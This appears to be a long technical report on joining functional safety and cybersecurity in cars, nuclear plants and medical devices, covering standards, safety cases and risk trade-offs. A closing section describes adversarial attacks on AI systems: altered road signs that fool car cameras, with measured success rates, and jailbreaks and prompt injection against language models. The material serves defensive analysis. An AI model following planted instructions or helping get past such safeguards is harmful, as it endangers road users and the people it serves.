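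Little information has to go from the security team to the safety team. ISO/SAE does not specifically require the security team to report that a rare hazard is easy to trigger, or the safety team to reconsider level B when it learns this. The security team may also decide to retain a risk. It must record its reasons, but no specific rule requires a safety engineer to agree. The safety case can therefore state that the risk of skidding is low while the cybersecurity case gives the same skid a risk value of 4. Both may be correct by their own standards, and someone who read only one case would not know about the other's rating.

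Neither analysis accounts well for the size of the fleet. A HARA considers one vehicle, and a TARA takes the viewpoint of the affected road users, so an attack that kills one driver and an attack that kills thousands can both be rated "severe". ISO/SAE 21434 lets companies add their own impact categories, so a carmaker could add one for the number of vehicles an attacker can reach at once, but it doesn't have to.

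### How far the link binds

The main requirement on the safety side is that a company maintain "effective communication channels between functional safety, cybersecurity, and other disciplines". Ward (2019), in *IEC 61508 and cybersecurity*, found it interesting that ISO had put this among the requirements for a safety culture. That makes it a duty of the organisation as a whole and does not require any specific exchange of information for a given car.

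ISO gives examples of what the security team might report, such as a weakness that could violate a safety goal or a security requirement that competes with a safety requirement. The annex also suggests that safety engineers analyse threats as hazards, to help make the HARA complete. But the whole annex is informative, and ISO states that informative content, including notes and examples, is only guidance. The annex does not describe the methods or technical content of the interaction between safety and security, because these depend on the organisation and the project.

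The ISO/SAE requirement is slightly more detailed. Companies must identify the disciplines that interact with cybersecurity and set up channels for exchanging relevant information. They must also determine "if and how" to integrate cybersecurity into existing processes, which leaves them free to decide against it. The standard suggests that teams exchange information on hazards, threat scenarios and conflicting requirements, but again only as an example.

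An assessor can therefore fail a company whose safety and security teams never talk, but will find it much harder to fail one whose teams meet every month without ever discussing the skid on ice. The word "effective" gives the assessor some grounds to fail the second company, but ISO doesn't say how to measure effectiveness.

### UN Regulation 155

Many countries now legally require carmakers to deal with attacks. UN Regulation 155 entered into force in January 2021, and the European Union has applied it to new types of vehicle since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. Under type approval, a national authority must approve a type (roughly, a model) before the manufacturer can sell it. The United States does not take part in this system, and manufacturers there certify their own cars.

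A manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for at most three years, showing that it has suitable processes for managing cybersecurity. For each vehicle type, it must also show the authority that it has assessed the risks, protected the vehicle and tested the protection. Grimm, Lautenbach and colleagues point out in *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434* (2023) that the manufacturer must also manage risks from its suppliers, keep its risk assessment current and be able to respond to new vulnerabilities. These duties go well beyond what the law required at the time of the Jeep recall.

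Following ISO/SAE 21434 is a good way to comply at least partly with the regulation, according to a UN document that Grimm and colleagues cite. One reason compliance is only partial is that the standard excludes systems outside the vehicle, such as the manufacturer's servers, although companies may consider them. The regulation does cover threats to those servers, which is where the flaws reported in November 2026 were.

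Grimm and colleagues also drew on their own projects and on discussions with practitioners in at least seven automotive companies. They found that ISO/SAE gives little help with keeping a TARA up to date, although the regulation requires companies to do so. A supplier may also be reluctant to tell the carmaker much about its component, because a list of attack paths is sensitive. ISO/SAE treats incident response as part of handling a known vulnerability, but a company may notice that someone is attacking its cars before it knows how. It then needs to contain the attack before looking for the flaw.

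Regulation 155 doesn't require a manufacturer to revise its HARA in light of its TARA, but it does affect some approvals that concern safety. Sabaliauskaite, Bryans and colleagues (2024) note in *TOMSAC* that compliance with Regulation 155 is a condition of approval under Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping.

### Automated driving

Cars with automated functions also come under ISO 21448, which covers the "safety of the intended functionality". The standard deals with dangerous behaviour when nothing has failed, for example when a camera mistakes a shadow for an obstacle. It includes foreseeable misuse by drivers but excludes cybersecurity threats. *Synchronisation of an Automotive Multi-Concern Development Process*, by Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, includes a chart that assigns malicious misuse to ISO/SAE 21434 alone.

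The same sensor error can fall under either standard, depending on its cause. A shiny road sign might produce a false echo in a car's lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and make the car brake for an obstacle that isn't there. ISO 21448 covers that case, but ISO/SAE 21434 applies if someone by the roadside produces the same echo with a transmitter. Engineers may need the same remedy for both, such as comparing the lidar with a camera, although a determined attacker might deceive the camera as well.

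ISO has also published guidance on automated driving. Its technical report ISO/TR 4804 (2020) covered safety and cybersecurity together, but Skoglund and colleagues thought it lacked practical detail on how to combine the standards. In 2025, ISO replaced the report with a technical specification, ISO/TS 5083, which discusses cybersecurity where it affects the safety of the automated driving system. Attacks and the safety argument are now covered in the same document, but the detailed work on threats still falls under ISO/SAE 21434.

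### Methods that combine the analyses

Researchers have proposed many ways to fill the gap the standards leave. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 68 methods for engineering safety and security together, in cars and many other industries. Only 20 of the methods drew on the relevant standards, and 49 did not address how to resolve conflicts between safety and security requirements.

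Li and colleagues replaced the HARA and TARA with a single analysis, which they tried on the automatic emergency braking of their experimental car. They looked for dangerous commands, such as braking when the road ahead is clear, and then drew a tree of possible causes that includes both failures and attacks. In one attack, someone connects to the car by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth and forges commands to the brake controller. In another, the attacker picks up the lidar's light signals and sends back false ones.

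They rated the risk with one table that combined controllability, severity and attack feasibility but left out exposure. They rated unintended braking at level C for safety and 4 out of 5 for security. An ordinary HARA with the same severity and controllability (S2 and C3) would also give level C if the driving situation were common, but only level A if it were rare. Their method therefore removes the reduction for rare situations, which an attacker could exploit.

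It also creates new problems. A worn-out sensor has no attack feasibility, so it is unclear how the table should rate ordinary faults, for which exposure does matter. Li and colleagues also take the highest of the four impact ratings as the overall severity, so a serious leak of personal data that endangers nobody could get safety level B on their table. Engineers would then apply strict measures against injury where there was no risk of injury.

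The result is also sensitive to small judgements. They gave the lidar attack 2 points for expertise, although their scale allows only 0, 3, 6 or 8. The total was 14, just inside the medium range. With 3 points the result would be the same, but with 0 the attack would become highly feasible and the safety level would rise from C to D.

Trentinaglia, Fockel and colleagues kept the two analyses separate but connected their results in *From HARA and TARA to Risk-Based Safety and Security Dependency Testing*. The paper is joint work by Fraunhofer IEM, a German research institute, and dSPACE, which sells test systems to carmakers. Their software takes the hazards from the HARA and the threats from the TARA, and traces how faults and attacks could spread through a model of the car. It then finds the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of faults and attacks that could cause each hazard.

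They demonstrated this on a model of an emergency braking system that compares data from a camera and a radar. In one minimal cut set, the car fails to brake if someone has tampered with the camera data and the radar also has a fault. Neither analysis alone would reveal this combination, because the HARA doesn't include tampering and the TARA doesn't include radar faults. The software then generates tests, such as one to check that the car still brakes when only the camera data has been tampered with. If the simulated car fails to brake in that test, the comparison between camera and radar isn't working as intended.

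The approach is promising because it gives the teams something definite to exchange, but engineers should be careful about being reassured by a cut set with two events. An attacker who keeps control of the camera only has to wait for the radar to develop a fault, or may find a way to tamper with both.

Sabaliauskaite and colleagues' method has seven points during development at which the safety, security and design teams compare results, and 26 tables for recording how safety and security goals, requirements and measures affect each other. They tried it on a platoon, a line of vehicles that drive close together and coordinate by radio. The method is easy to understand and fits in a spreadsheet, but filling in 26 tables for every function of a car would be a lot of work.

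Skoglund and colleagues proposed eight such points as the minimum necessary, but acknowledged that only an extensive evaluation could show whether they were sufficient. Piatek's thesis (2025) proposes a "Weighted Safety Score" that combines hazards and threats, with weights for different parts of the car. ISO/SAE deliberately provides no weights for comparing kinds of impact, and any choice of weights would be open to dispute.

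These methods mostly show that engineers can connect the two analyses. There is much less evidence about whether doing so makes cars safer or how much it costs. According to Sabaliauskaite and colleagues, a 2021 comparison of 14 methods based on system models found no large case studies.

### When safety and security requirements conflict

Many of the conflicts are about time. Vehicles in a platoon must react to each other almost at once, but encrypting a message and checking where it came from takes time. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues identified this conflict but didn't measure the delay. For example, two trucks travelling at 80 kilometres per hour cover about 22 metres a second. If encryption and checking delay the second truck's braking by 50 milliseconds, the gap shrinks by an extra 1.1 metres. That might be acceptable with a gap of 20 metres but not with one of five.

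Li and colleagues found the same tension within a single car. They compared four security requirements, including authentication and intrusion detection, with three safety requirements for reducing delays. Each security requirement affected at least one of the safety requirements.

Space is also limited, because a message on a traditional CAN network carries at most eight bytes of data. If engineers use three of them for an authentication code, which lets the brakes check that a message is genuine, five remain for the message itself. Each guess at the code then has about a one in 17 million chance of being right, so a forger making 100 guesses a second would succeed in about two days on average. A longer code would be harder to guess, but engineers might have to split the data over several messages, which adds more delay.

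The teams also have to decide what the brakes should do when a message fails a check. A security engineer will want the brakes to ignore it, but a safety engineer will point out that it may be a genuine order to brake from a unit whose keys are out of sync. The best response may depend on the message, since it is often safer to ignore an order to accelerate than an order to brake.

Sabaliauskaite and colleagues suggest sending safety-critical data immediately and reserving the more thorough security measures for less critical data. This would reduce the delay but give the weakest protection to the messages an attacker would most like to forge. Their other suggestion, hardware with enough capacity to do both jobs quickly, is more expensive but doesn't have this drawback.

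Fixing security flaws causes another conflict. When a security team learns of a serious flaw, it wants to update every car as soon as possible. Under ISO 26262, engineers must first analyse how the change affects safety and repeat any tests whose results it may have invalidated, because an error in the update could disable the brakes. The following invented figures show how close the decision can be.

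Suppose a month of testing would leave a 1% chance that someone attacks 10,000 cars in the meantime, so the expected number of cars attacked is 100. Suppose also that an untested update has a one in 10,000 chance of introducing a brake fault in all 1.4 million cars, so the expected number of faulty cars is 140. It is then slightly better to wait. If the chance of attack is 2%, the expected number of cars attacked rises to 200, and it is better to update at once. The security team has to supply the probability of an attack and the safety team the probability of a fault, but a TARA produces only a risk value from 1 to 5, which can't be used in this calculation.

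Carmakers can sometimes avoid the choice by cutting off the attacker's route first, as Sprint did for the Jeep. They could plan for this by designing cars so that they can switch off a remote function without affecting the brakes. Some vehicles also have two banks of memory, so they can install an update in one while running on the other. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues recommend this for commercial platoons that need to keep running. It reduces downtime and makes it easier to go back to the old software, but engineers still have to test the new version.

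### One standard or two

There is a reasonable case for keeping the standards separate. Fault analysis and attack analysis need different skills, and a TARA also covers privacy and theft, which have little to do with functional safety. Security engineers must revise their work whenever someone discovers a new kind of attack, while much of a safety analysis stays valid for years. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues quote a 1999 paper by Eames and Moffett, who thought it inappropriate in most situations to unify the two kinds of risk analysis and preferred to harmonise the techniques so that specialists could keep their own. The trouble with Li and colleagues' combined table supports this view.

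Critics mostly object that the link is weak. Skoglund and colleagues found that the standards gave little guidance on turning the general duty to cooperate into a practical process. In *Impact of security on safety*, Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher complain that vehicle standards do not address security and safety together, particularly when it comes to the hazardous consequences of an attack. A 2018 survey of European automotive organisations, cited by Sabaliauskaite and colleagues, found that most did not actively consider how safety and security requirements affect each other. That survey came before ISO/SAE 21434 and Regulation 155, so practice may well have improved since.

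The critics are right about the link, but the teams could communicate better without a single standard. ISO could turn a few of its examples into requirements without making either team learn the other's methods. The safety team would have to give the security team every high-severity hazard, including those assigned a low level only because they arise in rare situations. The security team would have to report every feasible attack that could cause one of those hazards or disable several protections at once.

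ISO could do this now, since neither standard has a new edition yet. The British Standards Institution's catalogue lists ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles. Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), as current but under review. In July 2024 ISO marked part 9 of ISO 26262 for revision. That part covers the analysis of dependent failures, which include the common mode failures described earlier for reactors, so a binding requirement to consider intruders would fit naturally there.

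## Rewriting a safety case to include attackers

A carmaker that writes separate safety and cybersecurity cases has to make sure the two fit together. It could instead include attackers in the safety case itself. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) worked out what this would change in *Security-Informed Safety: If It's Not Secure, It's Not Safe*, using an outline case for a device such as a smart sensor or medical infusion pump. They call the result a security-informed safety case, meaning one whose claims, arguments and evidence take attackers into account.

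### The claims for an infusion pump

An infusion pump feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. The top claim in the outline case is that the pump, once in use, delivers its service properly and safely. Before anyone considers attackers, the supporting claims are roughly these:

- Staff know how to use the pump, and somebody has configured it correctly.
- The pump that the hospital received is equivalent to the one that assessors evaluated.
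- The evaluated pump has the right safety properties, and its designers have dealt with its hazards and weaknesses.
- The pump will stay safe in future, because it or another system will detect and respond to events such as component failures.

The top claim only makes sense for a particular environment, which safety engineers often leave unstated. In the revised case, they have to state who might attack the pump, what resources those attackers might have, and which outside protections the argument relies on, such as the hospital's firewall. The boiler example in the first section covered all of this with one assumption, "no unauthorised access".

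Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud add a claim that the pump does not help anyone attack it or other systems. A pump that delivers every dose correctly could still give an intruder a way into the hospital's network. Confidentiality matters for a similar reason, since an attacker who learns the pump's software version may be able to use it to choose which known flaw to try.

The claim about the future changes more. Component failures and changes on the ward are fairly predictable, but attackers get better equipped, so the pump's protection can weaken even if the pump doesn't change. The manufacturer may have to shorten the pump's working life or design it for easier upgrades.

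The claims about configuration and training keep their wording but need more support. For example, the hospital might restrict who can change the dose limits and have a second person check each change.

The supply chain claim also keeps its wording, but much more depends on it. Even without attackers, it is hard to show that a slightly altered digital device is equivalent to the one tested. If an attacker replaces the software between the laboratory and the ward, the test results may all be accurate for the pump that was tested but not apply to the one in use.

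Attackers can also tamper with the evidence. Safety standards already require engineers to justify trusting their software tools, but mainly because the tools may contain mistakes. Once attackers are included, engineers must also consider a tool made to insert harmful code or a tester who hides a bad result. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud suggest mapping claims and evidence to the organisations responsible for them. The map could show that two reassuring reports came from the same laboratory, and so offer little protection if that laboratory is dishonest.

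They maintain, much as PAS 11281 does for cars, that the hazards stay the same and only their likelihoods change. This seems to contradict Hänninen and colleagues, who easily found new hazards in mining vehicles once they considered misuse. The difference probably comes from how engineers list hazards. A list that starts from dangerous states, such as "too much drug", should already cover most of what an attacker can do, but one that starts from component failures will miss any dangerous state that no single failure produces.

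Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud conclude that a significant portion of the safety case has to address security explicitly. Their example is a skeleton with no evidence, so it shows where a manufacturer would have to argue about attackers but not whether the argument would succeed.

### A smart device in a nuclear plant

Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues later applied the approach to "smart devices" in nuclear plants. These are instruments, such as radiation monitors and relays, with a microprocessor that the plant's staff cannot reprogram. To make the threat model concrete, they graded attackers by capability.

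| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| A | Somebody with no access to the system, such as an unskilled person running other people's scripts |
| B | Somebody with physical access, such as an engineer who plugs in a maintenance console without permission, or a person who unknowingly uses an infected laptop |
| C | Somebody with a basic understanding of security engineering, who uses the industry's ordinary tools and public information |
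| D | An expert who can practise on the equipment, has proprietary information and can influence knowledgeable insiders |
| E | An expert who builds new tools for the attack, rehearses it on large test beds and can influence expert insiders |

An engineer can then claim, for example, that the device stays safe against attackers up to level C, and an assessor can test that claim. Someone still has to choose the level, and Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues expect government agencies to advise on it, as with the design basis threat for reactors.

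They illustrate ageing with cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from a file that help to show whether anyone has altered it. Strong hashes become weak as researchers find ways to defeat them, which can happen well within the decades that a plant may keep a device. Security engineers therefore prefer not to depend on anything they can't easily change. This is difficult in a nuclear plant, where a device may be hard to reach and any change needs a new safety justification.

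For the supply chain, they suggest buying devices anonymously or at random, so that a supplier does not know which ones will go to a nuclear plant. They also suggest assessing the delivered devices instead of a typical example, and using digital signatures to check the software. Anonymous buying may be hard to combine with the British practice of auditing a supplier's processes and facilities in detail, because a supplier under audit can probably guess who the customer is.

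They discuss what an assessment should include but do not report a completed one. They think the British framework has the necessary components, including code analysis and supplier audits, but would need significant changes.

### The coffee cup

Both papers start from the typical claims in a device's safety case. *Using Assurance Cases to Prevent Malicious Behaviour from Targeting Safety Vulnerabilities*, by Bandur, Lawford and colleagues at McMaster University, gives a procedure for finding where malicious intent matters in any existing safety case. The paper demonstrates the procedure on the safety case for a fast-food coffee cup. The cup has no software, so the example keeps attention on malice in general instead of hacking.

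The original case assumes that the cup contains no toxic material, which lets the analysts concentrate on burns. The assumption is reasonable for a normal factory but fails if somebody wants to poison customers. The analysts mark it, then work down the case level by level, marking every other claim, assumption and piece of evidence that an attacker could undermine.

One branch of the safety case supports the claim that storage keeps the cups safe. Its supporting claims are that moisture, pressure and toxic substances will not harm the cups, that the packages carry storage instructions, and that somebody checks the storage weekly. To cover malice, the analysts first add claims that the company restricts and monitors access to the store, protects the packages from tampering, and vets the people who can get in.

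Bandur and colleagues warn that simply adding security claims creates a safety silo and a security silo inside the same document. The two sets of claims overlap, and engineers are less likely to notice when they interact. So the analysts also compare the wording. The safety claims are about cups and the security claims are about packages, so they rewrite both in terms of packages. For the weekly check, at least two people now inspect for damage and tampering, and their names go into a record that nobody can alter.

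The procedure depends on a good original case, since analysts can't question an assumption that nobody wrote down. Bandur and colleagues acknowledge that it is also not a full security analysis, and it doesn't cover an attack that harms the company without making the cup dangerous. They treat the number of inspectors as a placeholder, so the procedure shows that the company needs protection against a dishonest inspector but not how much protection it needs.

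### One case or two

Engineers disagree about how closely to join safety and security work. The best argument for a single security-informed case is that safety and security measures affect each other in ways that are easy to miss in separate documents. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *Code of Practice Cyber Security and Safety* (2020), produced with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example from aviation. Airlines have long put two pilots in the cockpit, partly in case one is taken ill. After the hijackings of September 2001, they fitted cockpit doors that resist intruders and can be kept locked from inside. In 2015 a suicidal co-pilot used the lock to keep the captain out of the cockpit of an Airbus A320 and flew the plane into the ground.

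The cockpit door defeated the safety measure of having two pilots, because the second pilot could not help from outside. A single case covering safety and security would at least have put the claim about the door next to the claim about the two pilots, though someone would still have had to think of a pilot as the attacker. The remedy of keeping two crew members in the cockpit at all times is also imperfect, since pilots had deliberately crashed aircraft before with someone else present.

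Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, argue that safety and security teams should work separately, with planned exchanges between them. Their strongest argument is that safety teams are often large and well established, while security teams are small and cannot attend every meeting a unified method requires. Engineers may also be overconfident when they judge risks in the other field. Johnson and Kelly say no unified method has been widely adopted, mainly because such methods are unrealistic for complex projects.

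In the Safety-Security Assurance Framework, each team keeps its own methods and shares information at agreed synchronisation points. The teams also record links between their results, for example between a flaw in a pump's radio and the hazard of an overdose. If the security team learns that the flaw is worse than it thought, the safety team can see from the link which hazard to reconsider. The main weakness is that nobody will be warned about a connection the teams failed to record.

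Malm, Ahonen and Välisalo (2018), researchers at VTT, Finland's technical research centre, recommend less integration in *Risk assessment of machinery system with respect to safety and cyber-security*. They would keep the two risk assessments separate and add any safety-critical security finding to the safety assessment. The safety team would also check security measures that might interfere with a safety function. They prefer this approach because most of the risks have little to do with each other, and engineers would waste most of their time if they had to consider threats and vulnerabilities for every relay that might fail.

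This is probably the cheapest approach, but it depends on someone recognising that a finding is safety-critical. A security analyst may not know that a slight loss of braking is dangerous on ice. Systems that look harmless can matter too. The *Rail Code of Practice for Security-Informed Safety*, from the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), warns that attackers might use a train's passenger wi-fi to reach more important systems. Malm and colleagues want both safety and security experts involved in the processes, which partly addresses the problem.

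These positions are more compatible than they first appear, because VTT's advice is about how to analyse risks and the security-informed case is about how to argue from the results. A company could follow VTT in letting specialists analyse relays and passwords separately, then write one argument wherever a safety claim depends on security. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud allow for this by dividing issues into safety only, security only, and both. IET does not advocate merging the disciplines completely either.

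### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires companies to reduce risks to people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually call this making risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means weighing the risk against the time, trouble and money needed to reduce it further. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud say that showing security risks are ALARP "will be problematical", and the IET found in 2020 that nobody had published guidance on how to do so for cyber attack.

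Suppose a new check on an infusion pump costs £50,000 over the life of the product, and the manufacturer values preventing a death at £2 million. If the check removes a 5% chance that a fault kills someone, the benefit is £100,000 and the manufacturer should install it. Suppose instead that the check protects against an attack, and experts put the chance of a fatal attack anywhere from one in 10,000 to one in 10. The benefit is then between £200 and £200,000, so comparing cost with benefit can justify either installing the check or leaving it out.

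The manufacturer can still work out how large the risk must be to justify the check, as with the security barrier at a reactor. The check is worth its cost if it removes at least a one in 40 chance of a death. Experts may be able to agree on whether the risk is above or below that figure, even if they can't agree on how large it is.

Splitting the work between safety and security teams makes this problem easier to overlook. According to the IET, security managers often work to a "risk appetite", the level of risk the organisation is willing to accept, and have no duty to go further once they reach it. A security team might therefore stop while the law still requires the company to do more for safety. In a single case, the engineer has to justify the whole risk to people under one test. This exposes the difference between the risk appetite and the legal duty, but it does not supply the missing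 probability.

As a partial solution, NPSA suggests that engineers might estimate the risk numerically for attackers up to a certain level of sophistication, then rely on resilience and incident management for more sophisticated ones, such as hostile states. This is workable, but choosing the level involves a judgement about likelihood, as choosing a design basis threat does.

### Arguments that expire

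A safety case normally stays valid until somebody changes the system or learns something new about it. When a researcher publishes a flaw, part of the argument about attackers can fail overnight. IET describes how an attack that once needed a state's resources can very quickly become possible for amateurs, for instance because someone has published a tool.

Johnson and Kelly observe that several major security patches may appear before a full joint analysis is finished. If a device received a patch every month and engineers needed six weeks to re-evaluate the whole case for each one, they would have 72 weeks of work each year and would never catch up. If links showed that only two of the twelve patches affected a safety claim, the work would fall to 12 weeks, provided that the links were correct for the other ten.

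Planned synchronisation therefore does best on this point, as long as teams also exchange information when something happens instead of waiting for the next scheduled meeting. VTT's approach can also work, since Malm and colleagues expect security audits to be more frequent than safety assessments, and only some findings would require reopening the safety work. A single case is the slowest to update unless its authors divide it carefully.

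Whichever approach they choose, engineers could write down what would make each claim untrue. For example, "Only an expert with custom tools can change the dose limits" would no longer be true if somebody released such a tool. NPSA gives the release of a tool as an example of what should prompt a new risk estimate. But somebody has to watch for such releases, and the original design team may have moved on years earlier.

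### Who may read the case

Johnson and Kelly also point out that a transparent safety argument reveals a system's weaknesses to attackers. The danger grows when engineers add security to the case, because a good security-informed case lists the likely attacks and explains how well each defence works. NPSA therefore wants people to keep such an analysis more confidential than safety analyses usually are.

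Keeping the whole document secret would stop outsiders from checking the ordinary safety claims. With separate cases, a company can publish the safety case and protect the security case, but readers then have to trust a security case they can't see, as they do in nuclear licensing. A reasonable compromise is to state openly which safety claims depend on security and let only trusted assessors see the details. Johnson and Kelly's framework includes steps for restricting what the teams share.

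Secrecy probably protects some systems better than others. Miller and Valasek could buy a Jeep and study it, so they didn't need a safety case to break into it. Someone planning to attack a particular chemical works can't buy a copy, so a detailed document about its defences would be much more useful to them.

### The guidance available now

Most of the British guidance tells companies to join safety and security without requiring one combined document. The IET acknowledges that safety engineers have commonly had explicit instructions to leave out malicious action. Its code sets out shared principles, such as making the board accountable for both. It also says security measures from existing guidance should be only a minimum for safety-related systems.

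NPSA's rail code recommends that the safety case provide assurance that the operator has adequately managed security threats to safety. Under the code, engineers should treat a network as open to attack unless they can guarantee its isolation, and somebody independent should examine whether security threats pose an unacceptable risk. If safety and security conflict, safety should generally take precedence unless the danger from an insecure system is too great, and the organisation should record its reasons. The railway standard EN 50126-1 leaves security out, but NPSA points out that another, EN 50129 (2018), requires a safety case to describe the protection against unauthorised access.

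NPSA's web page *Security-informed safety* calls a safety case "incomplete and unconvincing" if it does not consider security. The guidance collected there includes a general method, worked examples based on anonymised real systems, and guides to writing assurance cases.

For cars, the British Standards Institution (BSI) released a revised edition of PAS 11281 on 7 April 2026. BSI's *Connected automotive ecosystems* (2026) covers cyber and physical attacks that could compromise safety, and is free. It covers roadside equipment, repair facilities and digital services as well as cars, so it includes the manufacturers' servers that ISO/SAE 21434 leaves out. According to GEA's *PAS 11281*, a notice about the public consultation, NPSA sponsored the revision, and a PAS is a fast-track document rather than a full British or international standard.

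*Supporting Stakeholders with Codes of Practice* (2018) explained the method used to write the 2018 edition and the rail code. The method was to start from the claim that there is justified confidence that security issues pose no unacceptable risk to transport safety, work out what would support it, and check the result against existing guidance. The recommendations are outcomes, so companies can decide how to achieve them. The paper said an important next step was to show how a company that follows the code can use it in a safety case.

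A working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British association of safety engineers, has since addressed that step. The group's guidance, published in March 2025, gives a framework for building a "co-assurance" case, which covers both safety and security. It extends the technical principles in the IET's code and uses Johnson and Kelly's framework, so it favours separate safety and security work that leads to a joint argument. The group's web page, *Security Informed Safety Working Group*, lists further guidance still in development on including security in safety analysis, on risks that emerge during operation, and on trading safety risks against security risks.

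BSI (2025) also lists assumptions that companies make before and during a system's life when they combine functional safety and cybersecurity, along with indicators they can measure and test. A company could use such indicators to detect when an assumption of effective security is no longer true.

Practical examples have been slower to appear. In November 2025, a British government *Cyber Security Advisory* (2025) reported that until then there had been no model examples of how to integrate safety and human factors work with "Secure by Design", the practice of considering security from the start of a project.

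### Evidence that it helps

Evaluations of these methods mostly test whether they find problems, which is easier to measure than whether they prevent injuries. One of the more concrete results comes from the McMaster group, which in 2018 built a combined safety and security case for sending software updates to cars. The case helped the group find a vulnerability in an implementation of Uptane, a framework for protecting such updates. But the group came to doubt the method, which treated safety and security as equals, and developed the procedure for the coffee cup instead. Bandur and colleagues left a comparison of the two approaches to future work.

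Johnson (2020), in *Assuring Safety and Security*, evaluated the Safety-Security Assurance Framework partly through case studies, including an insulin pump and the British nuclear regulator's assessment principles. She found "some utility" in using it to model how safety and security are related and to identify organisational gaps. This modest result does not show that using the framework reveals more than a few good meetings between the safety and security teams would.

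VTT bases its recommendation on a comparison of standards and draft standards, and on reasoning about how the two kinds of risk differ. Malm and colleagues' point about wasted effort is plausible, but they did not measure how much effort a separate assessment saves or how many dangerous findings it misses.

One way to compare the methods would be to give several teams the same device with known weaknesses planted in it, assign each team a different method, and count how many of the dangerous weaknesses they find and how long they take. This would be more practical than counting accidents, because successful attacks that injure people are too rare for a company to notice a difference. The test would not show how often attackers would exploit those weaknesses, but it would give companies a better basis for choosing a method than the arguments of its inventors.

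## AI systems attacked through their ordinary inputs

The TRITON attackers spent at least a year inside the Saudi company's office network before they reached the safety controllers, and the researchers who took over the Jeep had to get in through its radio. A better barrier could have stopped either group. But someone attacking an AI system may only have to show it something or write to it. A car's camera has to take in every sign it passes, and a chatbot has to process whatever its users type.

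A firewall can't block an AI system's ordinary inputs without stopping the system from doing its job. IEC TR 63069 assumes a security perimeter, which for a chatbot would have to separate honest users from dishonest ones, but both visit the same website and open the same kind of account.

Language models face two main attacks of this kind. In a jailbreak, the user writes an input that gets the model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. In a prompt injection, where the user is usually the victim, someone plants instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from the user.

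### Altered road signs

In driving, researchers first demonstrated the problem on their own software. *DARTS* (2018) describes drive-by tests in which a research system misread altered signs in more than 90% of the frames where it detected them. The tests were small, with two signs for each type of attack and three runs for each result. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that a commercial car consistently misread altered speed limit signs in real driving, and describes this as the first successful attack on a commercial system.

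Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent car models from popular brands in the United States. They reproduced published attacks that hide a sign from the camera, and tried them on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs without inside knowledge of the cars' software. They tested 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, three times each.

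The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

Both successful attacks made the same model of car miss stop signs, so the success rate of those two attacks is much more relevant to that model's owners than the 6.67% average. An attacker can also find out which cars are vulnerable and target them. Wang and colleagues told the manufacturer but did not publicly identify the model.

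The failures are not conclusive either. An attack that works half the time has a one in eight chance of failing three times in a row. The researchers drove at 5 mph across the roof of a parking garage on sunny afternoons, and they used attacks that other people had developed. Someone who bought one of the cars and practised on it could probably do better.

Wang and colleagues think the cars' memory may be a major reason for the low success rate. Three of the four cars stored a sign in memory after detecting it for one second. The sign was still in memory a minute after the researchers hid it, and was cleared only after the car drove past the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to fool the camera the whole time it could detect the sign.

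Suppose there are 20 such moments, and an alteration hides the sign 90% of the time at each. If the moments are independent, the sign stays hidden throughout with probability

0.9^20 = 0.12, or about one time in eight.

Memory has the opposite effect on a fake sign, which only has to fool the camera once. If a fake works just 10% of the time at each moment, the car will register it at some point with probability

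1 − 0.9^20 = 0.88.

Successive moments are not independent, because the light and the angle change only gradually, so the true difference is probably smaller. The tests on the four cars covered only hidden signs, so the 6.67% can't be applied to fake ones. Memory also can't explain all the results, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that missed stop signs had it.

The harm a misread sign can do depends on how the car responds. Many cars only display the sign to the driver, who can still see the real one, but some react to it automatically. Anyone can fool both cars and human drivers by stealing a stop sign, but people soon notice that it is missing. An altered sign can look almost normal to them, so it may stay in place for longer.

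### Which standard covers the sign

A table in the introduction to ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), assigns causes of danger to different standards. ISO 21448 itself covers weaknesses in AI algorithms and the effects of a vehicle's surroundings, including "passive infrastructure", which presumably means things like road signs. The table assigns an "attack exploiting vehicle security vulnerabilities" to ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard.

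ISO 21448 clearly covers a faded road sign, but a deliberately altered one is harder to place. The attacker exploits the algorithm's lack of robustness to unusual inputs, which the standard names as one of its subjects. The sign is not part of the vehicle, and nobody has tampered with the car's electronics. But the standard excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. Safety and security engineers could therefore each reasonably treat the altered sign as the other team's responsibility.

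ISO has since published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), which extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components. It leaves the analysis of hazards and risks to those standards and others such as ISO/TS 5083. According to ISO, it covers dangerous behaviour caused by "output insufficiencies", systematic errors and random hardware errors. A misread sign is an insufficient output even if an attacker altered the sign, so an engineer could include attacks under output insufficiencies.

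ISO/PAS 8800's table of related publications does not list ISO/SAE 21434. But the specification does address attack, since Automotive IQ's *Understanding ISO/PAS 8800 in Vehicle Safety Systems*, a trade-site article, says it emphasises building in cybersecurity measures. The more likely problem is that engineers start from a list of hazards drawn up under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which both leave attackers to another standard. ISO has marked ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 for revision, and could use the revisions to specify which standard covers the altered sign.

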